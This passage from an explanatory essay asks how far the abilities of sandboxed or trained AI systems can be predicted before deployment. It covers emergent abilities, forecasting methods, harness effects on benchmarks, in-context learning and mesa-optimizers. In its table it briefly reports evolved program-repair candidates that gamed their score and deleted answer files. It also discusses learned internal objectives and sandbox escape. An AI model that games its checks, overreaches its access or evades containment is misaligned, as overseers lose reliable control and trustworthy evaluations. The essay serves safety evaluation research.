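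A simple example shows how the two curves can cross. Suppose the original model solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts. It averages 10% with one attempt, but with 50 attempts its chance of solving each problem is about 99.5% (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). Training raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem but lowers it to zero on the second. The trained model now averages 45% with one attempt and can't average more than 50% with any number of attempts.

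In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and used too few kinds of problem. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science questions and logic puzzles. They also periodically reset the reference model, which limits how far training can move the model from its starting point. The trained model solved some problems that the original had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the original model was weak, and they tended to grow with longer training.

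The two results are compatible, because they come from different amounts and kinds of training. It is harder to say what counts as a new skill, because a language model usually gives every possible text some tiny probability, so the original model could in principle produce any solution by luck. The arithmetic is the same as for Ng's ten-digit lock. If a proof needs 20 correct steps, raising the model's accuracy on each step from 50% to 95% raises its success rate from about one in a million to 36%. One could call this making an existing ability more reliable, but a tester who gave the original model 256 attempts would almost certainly have seen every one fail.

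By the same standard, AlphaZero learned nothing new either, because its first random player had a tiny chance of playing a perfect game. For safety testing, the useful comparison is between what a model can do before and after training in a realistic number of attempts. Given Yue and colleagues' result, testers also should not assume that a model has become safe because the trained version no longer solves a dangerous problem that the original could solve with enough attempts.

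### Skill without new information

Shannon's measure of information does not account for the computation needed to work out the consequences of known rules. The information inequality therefore does not show that self-play, which only works out such consequences, cannot teach a system anything.

The rules of chess, like those of checkers, determine the best move in every position. By Shannon's measure, a complete table of best moves would therefore give no new information to a beginner who has read the rules, but nobody can carry out the calculation needed to work out those moves. AlphaZero's training turned part of what the rules imply into a form that a computer could use to choose a move in a minute.

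Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that takes limited computation into account. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to some data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the second term is the average number of bits needed to describe the data with its help. The length of the best program is the *epiplexity* of the data, the amount of structure that an observer with that much time can extract from it. The second term measures what still looks random to that observer.

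Under this definition, a calculation that adds no information in Shannon's sense can still increase what a limited observer can learn. A short program can produce a long sequence of chess games full of patterns, and a learner can pick up those patterns from the games even if it could not have derived them from the program in the time available. A good pseudorandom number generator is also a short program, but its output has almost no structure that a limited observer can find. A learner may therefore gain a great deal or almost nothing from a long stream of data from a simulated world, and we cannot tell which from the length of the stream or the size of the simulator's code.

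Epiplexity does not remove the knowledge limit. It measures how much structure there is to learn, but as box-riding illustrates, that structure may not be useful elsewhere.

### Which limits held

The experiments differ in which limits their surroundings actually imposed:

| System | Knowledge limit | Skill limit | Effect limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's circuit | Not tested | Exceeded what many people expected; worked less well at untried temperatures | No breach reported |
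| Layzell's radio circuits | Failed: signals came in from nearby computers | Scored well without learning to oscillate steadily | No breach reported |
| Tierra | Nothing from outside after the start | Many strategies, all for copying | Held: programs stayed in the virtual computer |
| Program repair | Not tested | Some candidates scored well without repairing the program | Failed: a candidate deleted the answer files |
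| AlphaZero | Held: rules of the game only | Above human level, in the game it trained on | Held: legal moves only |
| Hide-and-seek | Held: simulated physics only | Six stages of strategy; modest benefits on new tasks | Held: agents stayed in the simulator |

Isolation itself did not keep the rewarded skill low in any of these cases. When systems failed to improve, the way they were trained was usually the cause. Thompson's earlier attempts failed because the score recorded only whether the output voltage was above or below a threshold, so small improvements did not raise it. Layzell's first attempts failed for a similar reason, and the hide-and-seek agents needed large updates and varied layouts to make progress.

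Systems could transfer their skills to only a narrow range of new tasks, especially when they had trained on a single task. The XLand results suggest that training on a greater variety of tasks widens that range, even if all of them are simulated. The variety of tasks, the amount of computation and the way the score rewards partial progress are therefore better guides to how far a sandboxed system's skills will reach than the fact that its world was closed.

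## Do abilities appear predictably during training?

Samuel's checkers program and AlphaZero both surpassed people inside closed games, so a developer who relies on a skill limit has to know when further training will push a system past that limit. Andrew Ng's confidence depends on abilities growing gradually enough for people to anticipate them. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether abilities do grow this way, mostly using language models, because developers have trained families of them that differ mainly in size.

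### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes it as paradoxical that language models improve predictably overall but can gain specific abilities abruptly. A model's loss on a broad range of text falls along a regular curve as developers add parameters, data and computing power in the right proportions, so they can estimate a large model's loss from small ones before paying to train it. Performance on a particular task, though, may stay near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then climb steeply. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters was correct 8% of the time, and the one with 175 billion was correct 80% of the time.

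Performance on a single task is harder to predict than overall loss. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than a seasonal average. Any one task is a tiny part of what the loss measures, so performance on it can change quickly while the loss hardly moves.

A few months later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of similar cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One of their examples gives a reason for caution in explaining a model's limits. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause,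 and proposed trying a different design. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and no major change of architecture.

Elicitation methods can also work only on models above a certain size. In one experiment, fine-tuning models to follow written instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but improved much larger ones. A tester who tried the method on small models and dropped it would have underestimated the large ones. The required size can change, however. Wei and colleagues noted that better training data can bring out an ability in a smaller model, and other researchers soon got smaller models of a different design to follow instructions.

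Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring explained part of the abruptness. On six of the tasks, they measured the models' loss on the correct answers and found that it fell even among small models whose accuracy had not improved. But the loss did not show at what model size accuracy would rise sharply.

### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, developed this suspicion into a general explanation. Suppose that a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and that p rises smoothly as models grow. If the answer is L tokens long, the tester gives credit only for a perfect answer, and the errors are independent, then the chance of getting credit is pᴸ. For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

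| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

A tester who counts only perfect answers may see a sudden jump in ability when counting wrong tokens would show steady progress, as with Ng's ten-digit lock.

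Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they scored the same answers by the number of tokens that would need correcting, instead of by exact match, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they asked many more questions, even the smaller models got more answers exactly right than chance would predict. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed cases of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests for language models, used one of two all-or-nothing scores: whether the answer matched exactly, or whether the model gave the correct option the highest probability.

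The formula assumes independent errors, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. For example, one mistaken carry can spoil several digits. If errors tend to occur together, more answers are entirely right for the same p. With p at 80%, the share of entirely right answers could be anywhere from 11% to 80%, with the upper limit reached if the model always gets either every token right or none. The more errors cluster, the smaller the predicted jump. Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

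For safety, the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. A combination lock stays shut if only nine of its ten digits are right, and an attack program with one wrong line may do nothing. A smoother score therefore doesn't make a harmful ability appear more gradually, but it does give people something to monitor beforehand.

The hidden score helps a planner only if someone tracks it and knows what value is dangerous. Even then, small errors about the score or the task can make the difference between a model that almost always fails and one that often succeeds. Suppose a planner thinks that an attack needs 100 correct steps, and forecasts that the next model will get each step right 97% of the time. The model should then succeed in about 5% of attempts. If it actually gets each step right 95% of the time, it will succeed in only 0.6% of attempts, and if it does so 99% of the time,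 it will succeed in 37%. If the forecast is exact but the attack needs only 50 steps, the model will succeed in 22% of attempts. A model that can notice and correct its own mistakes may do better still.

### Whether an ability will appear

A developer may want to predict whether or when a system will acquire a particular ability, or to know which abilities to look for. The argument about scoring is mostly about when abilities appear, and it assumes that a model's size determines what the model can do. Most studies plotted only one training run at each size, so they could not show whether a second run would have produced the same results.

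In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of random seeds. A seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting values of the parameters. The researchers trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of models that could do the longer sums and one of models that mostly failed. The models in both clusters had the same architecture and kind of training.

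Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which changes continuously, and still found two clusters, so the scoring rule did not cause the split.

The proportion of successful models rose gradually with size, but someone who trained one model at each size could easily see a jump. Suppose the chance of success is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five successive sizes. One series of models might fail at the first three sizes and succeed at the last two. Another, trained the same way from different seeds, might jump one size earlier.

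Models also had to reach a minimum size to do the longer sums. One-layer models could not do them however wide they were, and when the researchers varied depth, highly successful models first appeared at three layers. But most runs did not succeed until the models were considerably deeper, so a developer who trained only one model at the minimum size would probably have missed the ability.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost far too much, so Zhao and colleagues took a half-billion-parameter version of the Qwen2.5 language model, randomised its last attention layer and its output layer in 80 different ways, and trained each copy further on news text mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, nearly all the copies scored close to zero because they failed to answer in the required format. At 10% the copies split into two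 clusters, and above 20% they all did about as well as guessing or better. A model three times the size consistently reached that level with only 10%. The experiment shows that random variation can matter in a real language model, but the clusters differed mainly in whether the copies could use the answer format, which is a modest ability.

A test showing that one trained model lacks an ability is weaker evidence about the training method than about that model. If the developers train again from a new random seed, they may get a model that has the ability. To test the method, they would have to count each training run as one trial. Even if 30 trained models all lacked the ability, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that the next one will have it would be about 10%.

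A large model's performance is hard to forecast from smaller models, even on a specific task. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which as few as 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale. On other tasks, performance may jump, get worse, or fall before it recovers.

Lourie and colleagues are more optimistic about forecasting loss, even from models with as few as 4 million parameters. But they had to search thoroughly for good training settings, such as the size of each update. They could not see any regular curve when they tried 4 settings at each model size, but could fit an accurate one with 256. They also rely on a finding that models trained on the same data have the same abilities once they reach the same loss, even if their sizes and architectures differ. This gives some support to OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity for safety thresholds,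 although different companies train on different data. The finding probably holds better for averages over many skills than for single skills, since Zhao and colleagues' models learned from the same data and still ended up with different abilities. Even a developer who correctly forecasts a loss that no model has reached does not know which abilities will come with it.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, use a more task-specific signal. They run a model on an expert's worked solution and record, at each token, how highly the model ranked the expert's token and how uncertain its prediction was. A model that cannot yet solve the problem may still give a high probability to the crucial steps when given the earlier ones. Patel and colleagues compute 80 measures from these records and combine the most useful ones.

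In one test, they ranked 18 models on difficult problems in mathematics, science and programming. They fitted the combination of measures on some problem sets and tried it on others. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the models' true order (1 means an identical order, 0 no relation), compared with 0.36 for a ranking by loss on general web text. In another test, measurements from early in training predicted accuracy after 18 times as much computation, with roughly half the error of existing methods.

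The method might suit dangerous tasks because the model only has to read a solution, not carry it out. But someone has to know the task and write the solution, and writing one for a biological weapon would itself be hazardous. Halving the error may also not be enough if the safety margin is narrow.

### When an ability will appear

Random variation also affects when abilities appear. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a set of language models whose saved checkpoints are public. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds at each size. In one task, a model saw a sequence of numbers, then the same sequence without its last number, and had to supply the missing number.

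At each of the two largest sizes, all ten models learned the task, but at smaller sizes some never did. Models of the same size learned it at different points in the 143,000 steps of training, though larger models learned it earlier on average. When a model learned the task, the probability it gave to the correct number stayed very low and then rose steeply between two neighbouring checkpoints, which were 1,000 steps apart for most of training.

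The answer to this task is a single token, so the jump cannot come from requiring many tokens to be right at once. Measuring the token's probability could still exaggerate a late improvement. If a model's loss on the token falls steadily from 7 to 0.7, the token's probability rises from 0.1% to 50%, mostly at the end. But Baherwani and colleagues also trained small models on artificial tasks, and the loss itself stayed flat for long periods and then dropped sharply. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures of a model's behaviour. Some abrupt changes therefore seem to happen inside the models.

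Baherwani and colleagues traced the change to attention. Pythia models, like most language models, contain many attention heads. As the model processes each token, every head gives a weight to each token so far, which determines where the head takes information from. To finish the repeated sequence, a model has to find where the current number occurred before and copy the number that came after it. The relevant heads spread their weights almost evenly before the jump, but afterwards one head concentrated its weights on the previous token and another on the number to be copied.

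To test whether these patterns caused the ability, the researchers compared the last checkpoint that failed with the first that succeeded:

1. They ran the later checkpoint on the prompt and recorded each head's attention weights.
2. They ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, forcing one head at a time to use the later weights.
3. They picked the 16 heads that raised the probability of the correct answer most.
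4. They ran the earlier checkpoint again with the later weights in all 16 heads.

The earlier checkpoint could then do the task almost as well as the later one. The rest of its network could already use the right attention weights, but its attention heads had not yet learned to produce them. A checkpoint can therefore score zero on a task even when it is very close to having the ability.

The artificial tasks suggest why a model might make no visible progress for so long. In one, the model was given a row of bits and had to work out a second row, in which each bit was 1 if a hidden set of bits from the first row contained an odd number of 1s. Models could learn the task for sets of any size when each row had 8 bits. With 32 bits, they had almost always failed to learn it after 10,000 steps unless each set contained one bit or all of them. There are 32 ways to choose one bit out of 32, but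 about 601 million ways to choose 16. Gradient descent does not try the sets one by one, so these numbers are only a rough guide to the difficulty.

When Baherwani and colleagues pushed the attention heads towards the correct bits, models learned almost immediately, even on a version of the task where they had made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. The researchers think each head may search for patterns separately. That would help explain why larger models, which have more heads, usually find the right patterns sooner.

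This account is also consistent with a smooth loss curve. If a model acquires thousands of small skills, each abruptly and at a different time, its overall loss can still fall smoothly. A developer who watches only the overall loss will not see when the model gains each skill.

One of their smaller experiments is relevant to closed training worlds. Before training models on text, the researchers trained some of them on matched brackets or on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change by fixed rules. Some abilities with text then tended to appear earlier, even though the artificial data contained no facts about the outside world. The result is weak, because the researchers used only four seeds and not every ability benefited. But it suggests that a system trained on meaningless patterns could later learn faster from human writing.

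Baherwani and colleagues studied elementary tasks in models with fewer than a billion parameters. They say it is an open question whether the same is true of sophisticated abilities in larger models.

If one internal pattern has to form before an ability can appear, developers could use the pattern as a warning. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested this on small models. The ability was induction, the same kind of copying from earlier in a sequence, and its known precursor is an attention head that attends to the previous token. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an invented language, using identical settings but different random seeds, and recorded when the precursor formed in each.

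Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The precursor usually formed 975 steps earlier, a lead of about 15% of the training completed by the time induction appeared. It also almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models would acquire induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977. An alarm based on the training loss predicted the order equally well but came only 50 steps ahead, when the change was already under way. Early traces of copying in a model's behaviour did not help predict when induction would appear.

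Howe then froze the forecasting rule and applied it to new runs. The rule gave a range of steps for each run, and induction appeared within that range in all 10 runs with a wider model and in 9 out of 10 with a different invented language. These are good results, but the timing varied little in the original 30 runs. A single guess of step 6,525, chosen after seeing those runs, would have been within 875 steps for every one of them.

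Howe also looked for conditions in which the rule would fail. In a language where attending to the previous token was useful for another reason, the precursor formed even in models that could not learn induction, and the alarm was false in all 10 such runs. The false alarms disappeared when Howe also required an early sign of copying. Halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, more than doubled the delay between precursor and ability, so a fixed forecast of 975 steps would have failed. A proportional rule worked better, with the ability appearing at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm. Under this rule, an alarm at step 5,000 would predict induction at around step 5,950, with a likely range of 5,550 to 6,800. The rule was right in all five runs at a learning rate that Howe had not tried before.

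A company could not easily do the same for an ability that worries it. Howe points out that most such abilities have no known precursor and that companies training the largest models have only one run of each. They also have no runs in which the ability was deliberately blocked, so they can't measure how often an alarm is false. An ability can also fade after it appears. The Pythia model with 70 million parameters partly lost induction late in training, so the final version of a model isn't necessarily its most able one.

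### Which abilities to look for

All of these forecasts are for abilities that somebody has already named. Patel and colleagues' method requires worked solutions to a task, and Howe's requires knowing what has to form inside the model before the ability appears. But Ganguli and colleagues warn that people may not know about an ability, or a whole area of competence, until someone happens to provide an input that brings it out. In one of their experiments, larger language models worked better as simple recommendation systems, despite having very little training data of that kind.

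A product's purpose is a poor guide to what its model can do. The game *AI Dungeon* used a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for fantasy role-play, but players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any subject. The fine-tuning had added a specialised use without removing the model's general abilities.

Wei and colleagues suggest looking for future emergent abilities among the tasks that current models fail. They considered dozens of BIG-Bench tests prime candidates because the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models at the time did no better than chance on them. This is a sensible place to start, but it covers only tasks that someone has already written a test for.

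An alarm that didn't require naming the ability in advance would be more useful, but there is little evidence for one. Baherwani and colleagues mention a method for finding hidden breakthroughs in a smooth loss curve without specifying them beforehand. But detecting a change is easier than forecasting one, and people would still have to work out what the model had learned. Howe tried a warning signal that did not use the correct answers to a task. In early experiments, it seemed to give 34,200 steps of notice. In a follow-up test, it raised false alarms and was found to be responding largely to a change the experimenter had made to the training.

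The developers of the building game would probably test for planning and for balancing loads, because they reward the system for building towers and bridges. They would not discover that it could schedule trains unless someone thought to give it a scheduling problem.

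## What a trained system gains when it runs

After the developers of the building game stop training the system, it might still build bridges that it could not build before, without any change to its parameters. It might do so if they gave it longer to plan each placement, somewhere to keep notes, a program that calculates loads or a hundred tries at the same river. The parameters determine what the system outputs for a given input and amount of computation, but not what the input is, how long the computation runs or what other programs do with the output.

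Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure such gains on one scale. For each technique, they estimated how many times as much computing power a model's training would have needed to produce the same improvement without the technique. They called this number the *compute-equivalent gain*. Toolformer, for example, is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a calendar. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3's training had used about 20 times as much computing power, so the gain was at least that large.

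Other techniques brought gains of a similar size, usually at the price of more computation for each answer:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one benchmark, less on others | 5 to 50 times as high |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| Having a second program rate 100 candidate answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 times |
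| Letting copies of a model share out a task and keep notes | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | About 80 times |

Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other people's experiments and had little confidence in any single one. A gain of 20 on an arithmetic benchmark does not make a model as useful overall as one with 20 times the training, because many of the techniques help with only some kinds of task. Some, including Toolformer's, require extra training, typically less than 1% of the original amount. For safety, the exact figures matter less than who can use the techniques. Few organisations could afford the estimated $50 million of computing power used to train GPT-4, but almost anyone with access to a model can ask it the same question a hundred times.

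### Reasoning, memory and tools

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then reach the goal. The score depends on how few actions the player takes compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two sets of results on the same day for Astra, which OpenAI had just rated Critical for cybersecurity. Both sets used the same model but different *harnesses*, the programs that pass a model its inputs and carry out its actions. The Standard harness carried forward only the notes that Astra selected. The Provider Adapter harness preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed the conversation when it grew long.

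| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

In the Standard harness, Astra scored much better at maximum effort than at medium, but worse at low effort than with no reasoning. In the Provider Adapter, the effort setting hardly affected its score. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. Every Provider Adapter run cost less than its Standard counterpart, so higher spending doesn't explain the difference.

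OpenAI had found the likely reason in July, when it investigated why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so badly on these games. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting old moves. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in finding conditions that favor its own model, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra show the same pattern.

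Not all of Astra's success came from its harness. Many reports compared its 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two figures came from different harnesses, as The Next Web later noted after making the same comparison itself. In the Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies on equal terms, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a large improvement between models. The 99.9% figure is more relevant to what harm a model could do, since users can choose the harness that works best.

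ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, which gave it a sandbox where it could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way, then one for combat, one for moving patrols and one that checked its predictions against what happened. The experimenters had supplied only the means to run code. A system in a sandbox can therefore end up with more tools than its designers put there. ARC Prize saw no evidence that Astra tried to get out of the sandbox.

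### Learning from what is in front of it

A language model can use facts and rules first given to it in its input, which researchers call *in-context learning*. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with material that was largely absent from the models' training. Experts created some of the material, including a legal system for a fictional country, new programming languages and altered scientific definitions, and took the rest from obscure documents and recent findings. They then wrote 1,899 tasks that depended on this material. A model tested without the material solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. When ten models were given the material, GPT-5.1 did best, solving 23.7%.

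An answer counted as correct only if it met every criterion, and tasks had about 17 on average. But the models also often ignored or misapplied what they had just read. They did worst when they had to discover a law from data or work within a simulated environment, solving 11.8% of those tasks on average. More reasoning did not help much, raising GPT-5.1's overall result from 21.2% to 23.7%.

All of these models are older than Astra. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, players have to discover the rules as they play. At maximum effort and in its better harness, Astra took fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels it was given. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so this result does not show that Astra would learn a legal system equally well. But CL-bench's low scores are no longer a reliable guide to how much a new model can learn in one session.

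A system can also use what it learns on one task in later ones. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* gives systems 301 tasks in six sequences and measures how well they use earlier experience. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with ordinary in-context learning ranked first. The same model in Claude Code, a more elaborate agent program, gained as much from experience on average but cost more.

In-context learning can also take a system past the knowledge limit of a closed training world. If the building system could read, a few pages of pasted text would take it past its limit of 80,000 bits about the outside world.

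### How fixed parameters can adapt

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, explain how a context can act like a change of parameters. In a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, an attention layer combines information from the context into a vector, a list of numbers. The next layer multiplies this vector by a matrix of weights, W. Let a be the vector that the attention layer produces for the current token alone, and a + d the vector it produces when the context is present. With the context, the next layer computes W(a + d). It would get exactly the same result without the context if its weights were W + ΔW, where

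ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

This works because aᵀa = ‖a‖², so multiplying ΔW by a gives Wd, the part that the context contributed. With single numbers in place of vectors, if W is 2 and the context changes the input from a = 3 to 4.5, the layer outputs 2 × 4.5 = 9. Without the context, a weight of 3 would give the same output, since 3 × 3 = 9.

The stored weights never actually change, and the equivalent change is different for each token. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025), which extends the result to models built like Llama and Gemma, stresses that someone would have to recompute the change at every step. The equivalence also holds for a network with random weights, which learns nothing useful from its input. The result therefore shows that fixed weights don't prevent a model from adapting, but it doesn't show that any particular model adapts well.

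Useful adaptation depends on which weights training produces. Dherin and colleagues give weights for a simplified network that make reading a set of examples equivalent to one step of gradient descent. Suppose the network predicts y as ωx, starts with ω = 0, and reads two examples, one with x = 1 and y = 2 and the other with x = 2 and y = 4. The gradient of half the squared error is (0 − 2) × 1 + (0 − 4) × 2 = −10, so a step of size 0.1 moves ω from 0 to 1. For x = 3, the network now predicts 3 instead of 0, which is halfway to the correct answer of 6.

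Large models may not work like this. *When Context Sticks* (2026) reviews competing explanations. Among them are that a model infers which familiar kind of task it is facing, and that it relies on the copying heads behind induction. These could all be partly right, since a model may use different methods for different tasks.

### Learned algorithms that search

AlphaZero's programmers wrote the search algorithm it runs before each move. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues asked when training might produce a search algorithm that nobody wrote. They call a trained system a *mesa-optimizer* if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective of its own. Such a system could work out what to do in situations its training didn't cover.

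They expect varied training worlds to favour such systems, and illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose the world contains N kinds of situation, each requiring a different way of acting. Let P be the total optimisation that training can apply, measured in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the range of options. Training can spend f(x) bits on building a system that does x bits of searching for itself whenever it runs, and divide the remainder among the N situations. Each situation then receives

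(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². With 10 kinds of situation, the best value of x is 5, and the system's own search supplies only 5 of about 1,003 bits. With 100 kinds, the best value is 50, and its own search supplies 50 of 125 bits. As the number of situations grows, training can put less into the ready-made responses for each one, while a general search takes the same effort to build and works in all of them.

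Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and it assumes that situations have nothing in common and that gradient descent has no difficulty finding a search procedure. But it gives a reason to expect that developers who enrich a sandbox to make a system more useful will also make it more adaptable. This fits the results from XLand, where agents trained on many games gained skills that weren't specific to any one game.

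In 2019 the evidence for learned algorithms of this kind came from a few small projects. Hubinger and colleagues mention two, by Wang and colleagues and by Duan and colleagues. Both groups claimed that a trained network was running its own learning procedure, because it could handle new tasks without retraining. There is now plenty of evidence that systems with fixed parameters adapt, but less that they do so by searching for ways to meet an objective. Hubinger and colleagues define a mesa-optimizer by its internal workings, so adaptable behavior is not enough to identify one, because a model that copies patterns from its context may also look adaptable.

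Whichever method it uses, a system that can save intermediate results can complete calculations too long for a single answer. Hubinger and colleagues point out that running a system for longer than in training, or giving it more memories, puts it in conditions that training did not cover. An hour-long test may therefore not show what the system would do after a week of accumulating notes.

### Repeated attempts and several copies

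If a system solves a task in 1% of attempts, its chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

It takes 299 attempts to raise this to 95%, which is the 3/n bound seen from the other side.

Repeated attempts help less if the 1% is an average over tasks with different success rates. If the system always solves one task in a hundred and never solves the others, 100 attempts at each will still solve only 1% of them. If it has a 2% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, 100 attempts at each will solve about 43%. A single attempt at each task solves 1% on average in both cases, so it cannot distinguish between them.

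Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, found a mixture of this sort. They tested the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt at each and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt result at the time. If every problem had had the same 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, 20 attempts would have solved about 97% of them. Instead, the model failed all 250 attempts on 44% of the problems.

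Extra attempts can stop helping. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath 32 times and ruled out the possibility that the model would solve many more problems with 100 more attempts (*Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*). That limit applied to GPT-5 and its contemporaries, and a newer model can have a higher one.

A success is also useless to someone who cannot recognise it. A person who picks one of the 100 answers at random still has a 1% chance of being right. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also 1% of wrong ones, and the person uses the first answer it accepts. The chance of ending up with a correct answer is then about 44%, compared with 63% for a perfect checker, and about half the accepted answers are wrong. Repetition works best for tasks such as writing programs that must pass tests or proofs that a computer can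 check. It also works well for an attacker trying to open a lock, who can see which attempt worked.

Running 100 copies at once fits 100 hours of attempts into one hour. Copies have the same parameters, so they tend to share blind spots and may all fail on the same step. They can also divide a task, as in the last row of Davidson and colleagues' figures, but this does not always help. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lets models hand parts of a problem to subagents in its test on open mathematical problems. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports that in an earlier test on other conjectures, models with this option were no more accurate than models in a basic setup.

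### One model on two budgets

The test consists of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so there is almost no doubt about which attempts succeed. The model has no network connection, but it has mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved 2 of the 68, with one attempt at each and a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and that four other models solved none.

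Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and variations in the setup. Across all attempts it reportedly solved five:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The budget affected the official score. Astra's prices were not yet public, so the harness calculated its spending at an older model's rates and let it spend nearly twice the intended amount. During that run, Astra disproved problem 1, which dates from 1931, at a true cost of $405. Adamczewski and Bloom did not count this result because it cost more than $300. A $100 limit would also have changed the result for problem 74, since only two of its six solutions cost less than that.

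Spending more also had limits. The whole effort cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Astra made 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems, about three per problem, and solved none. A problem with a one-in-three chance of being solved on each attempt would still go unsolved after three attempts about 30% of the time, so Astra may have been able to solve a few of the 56. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 had been solved by 29 October, many of them in a large release of proofs from OpenAI. That count includes work by other systems and possibly by people, so it doesn't measure Astra's ability.

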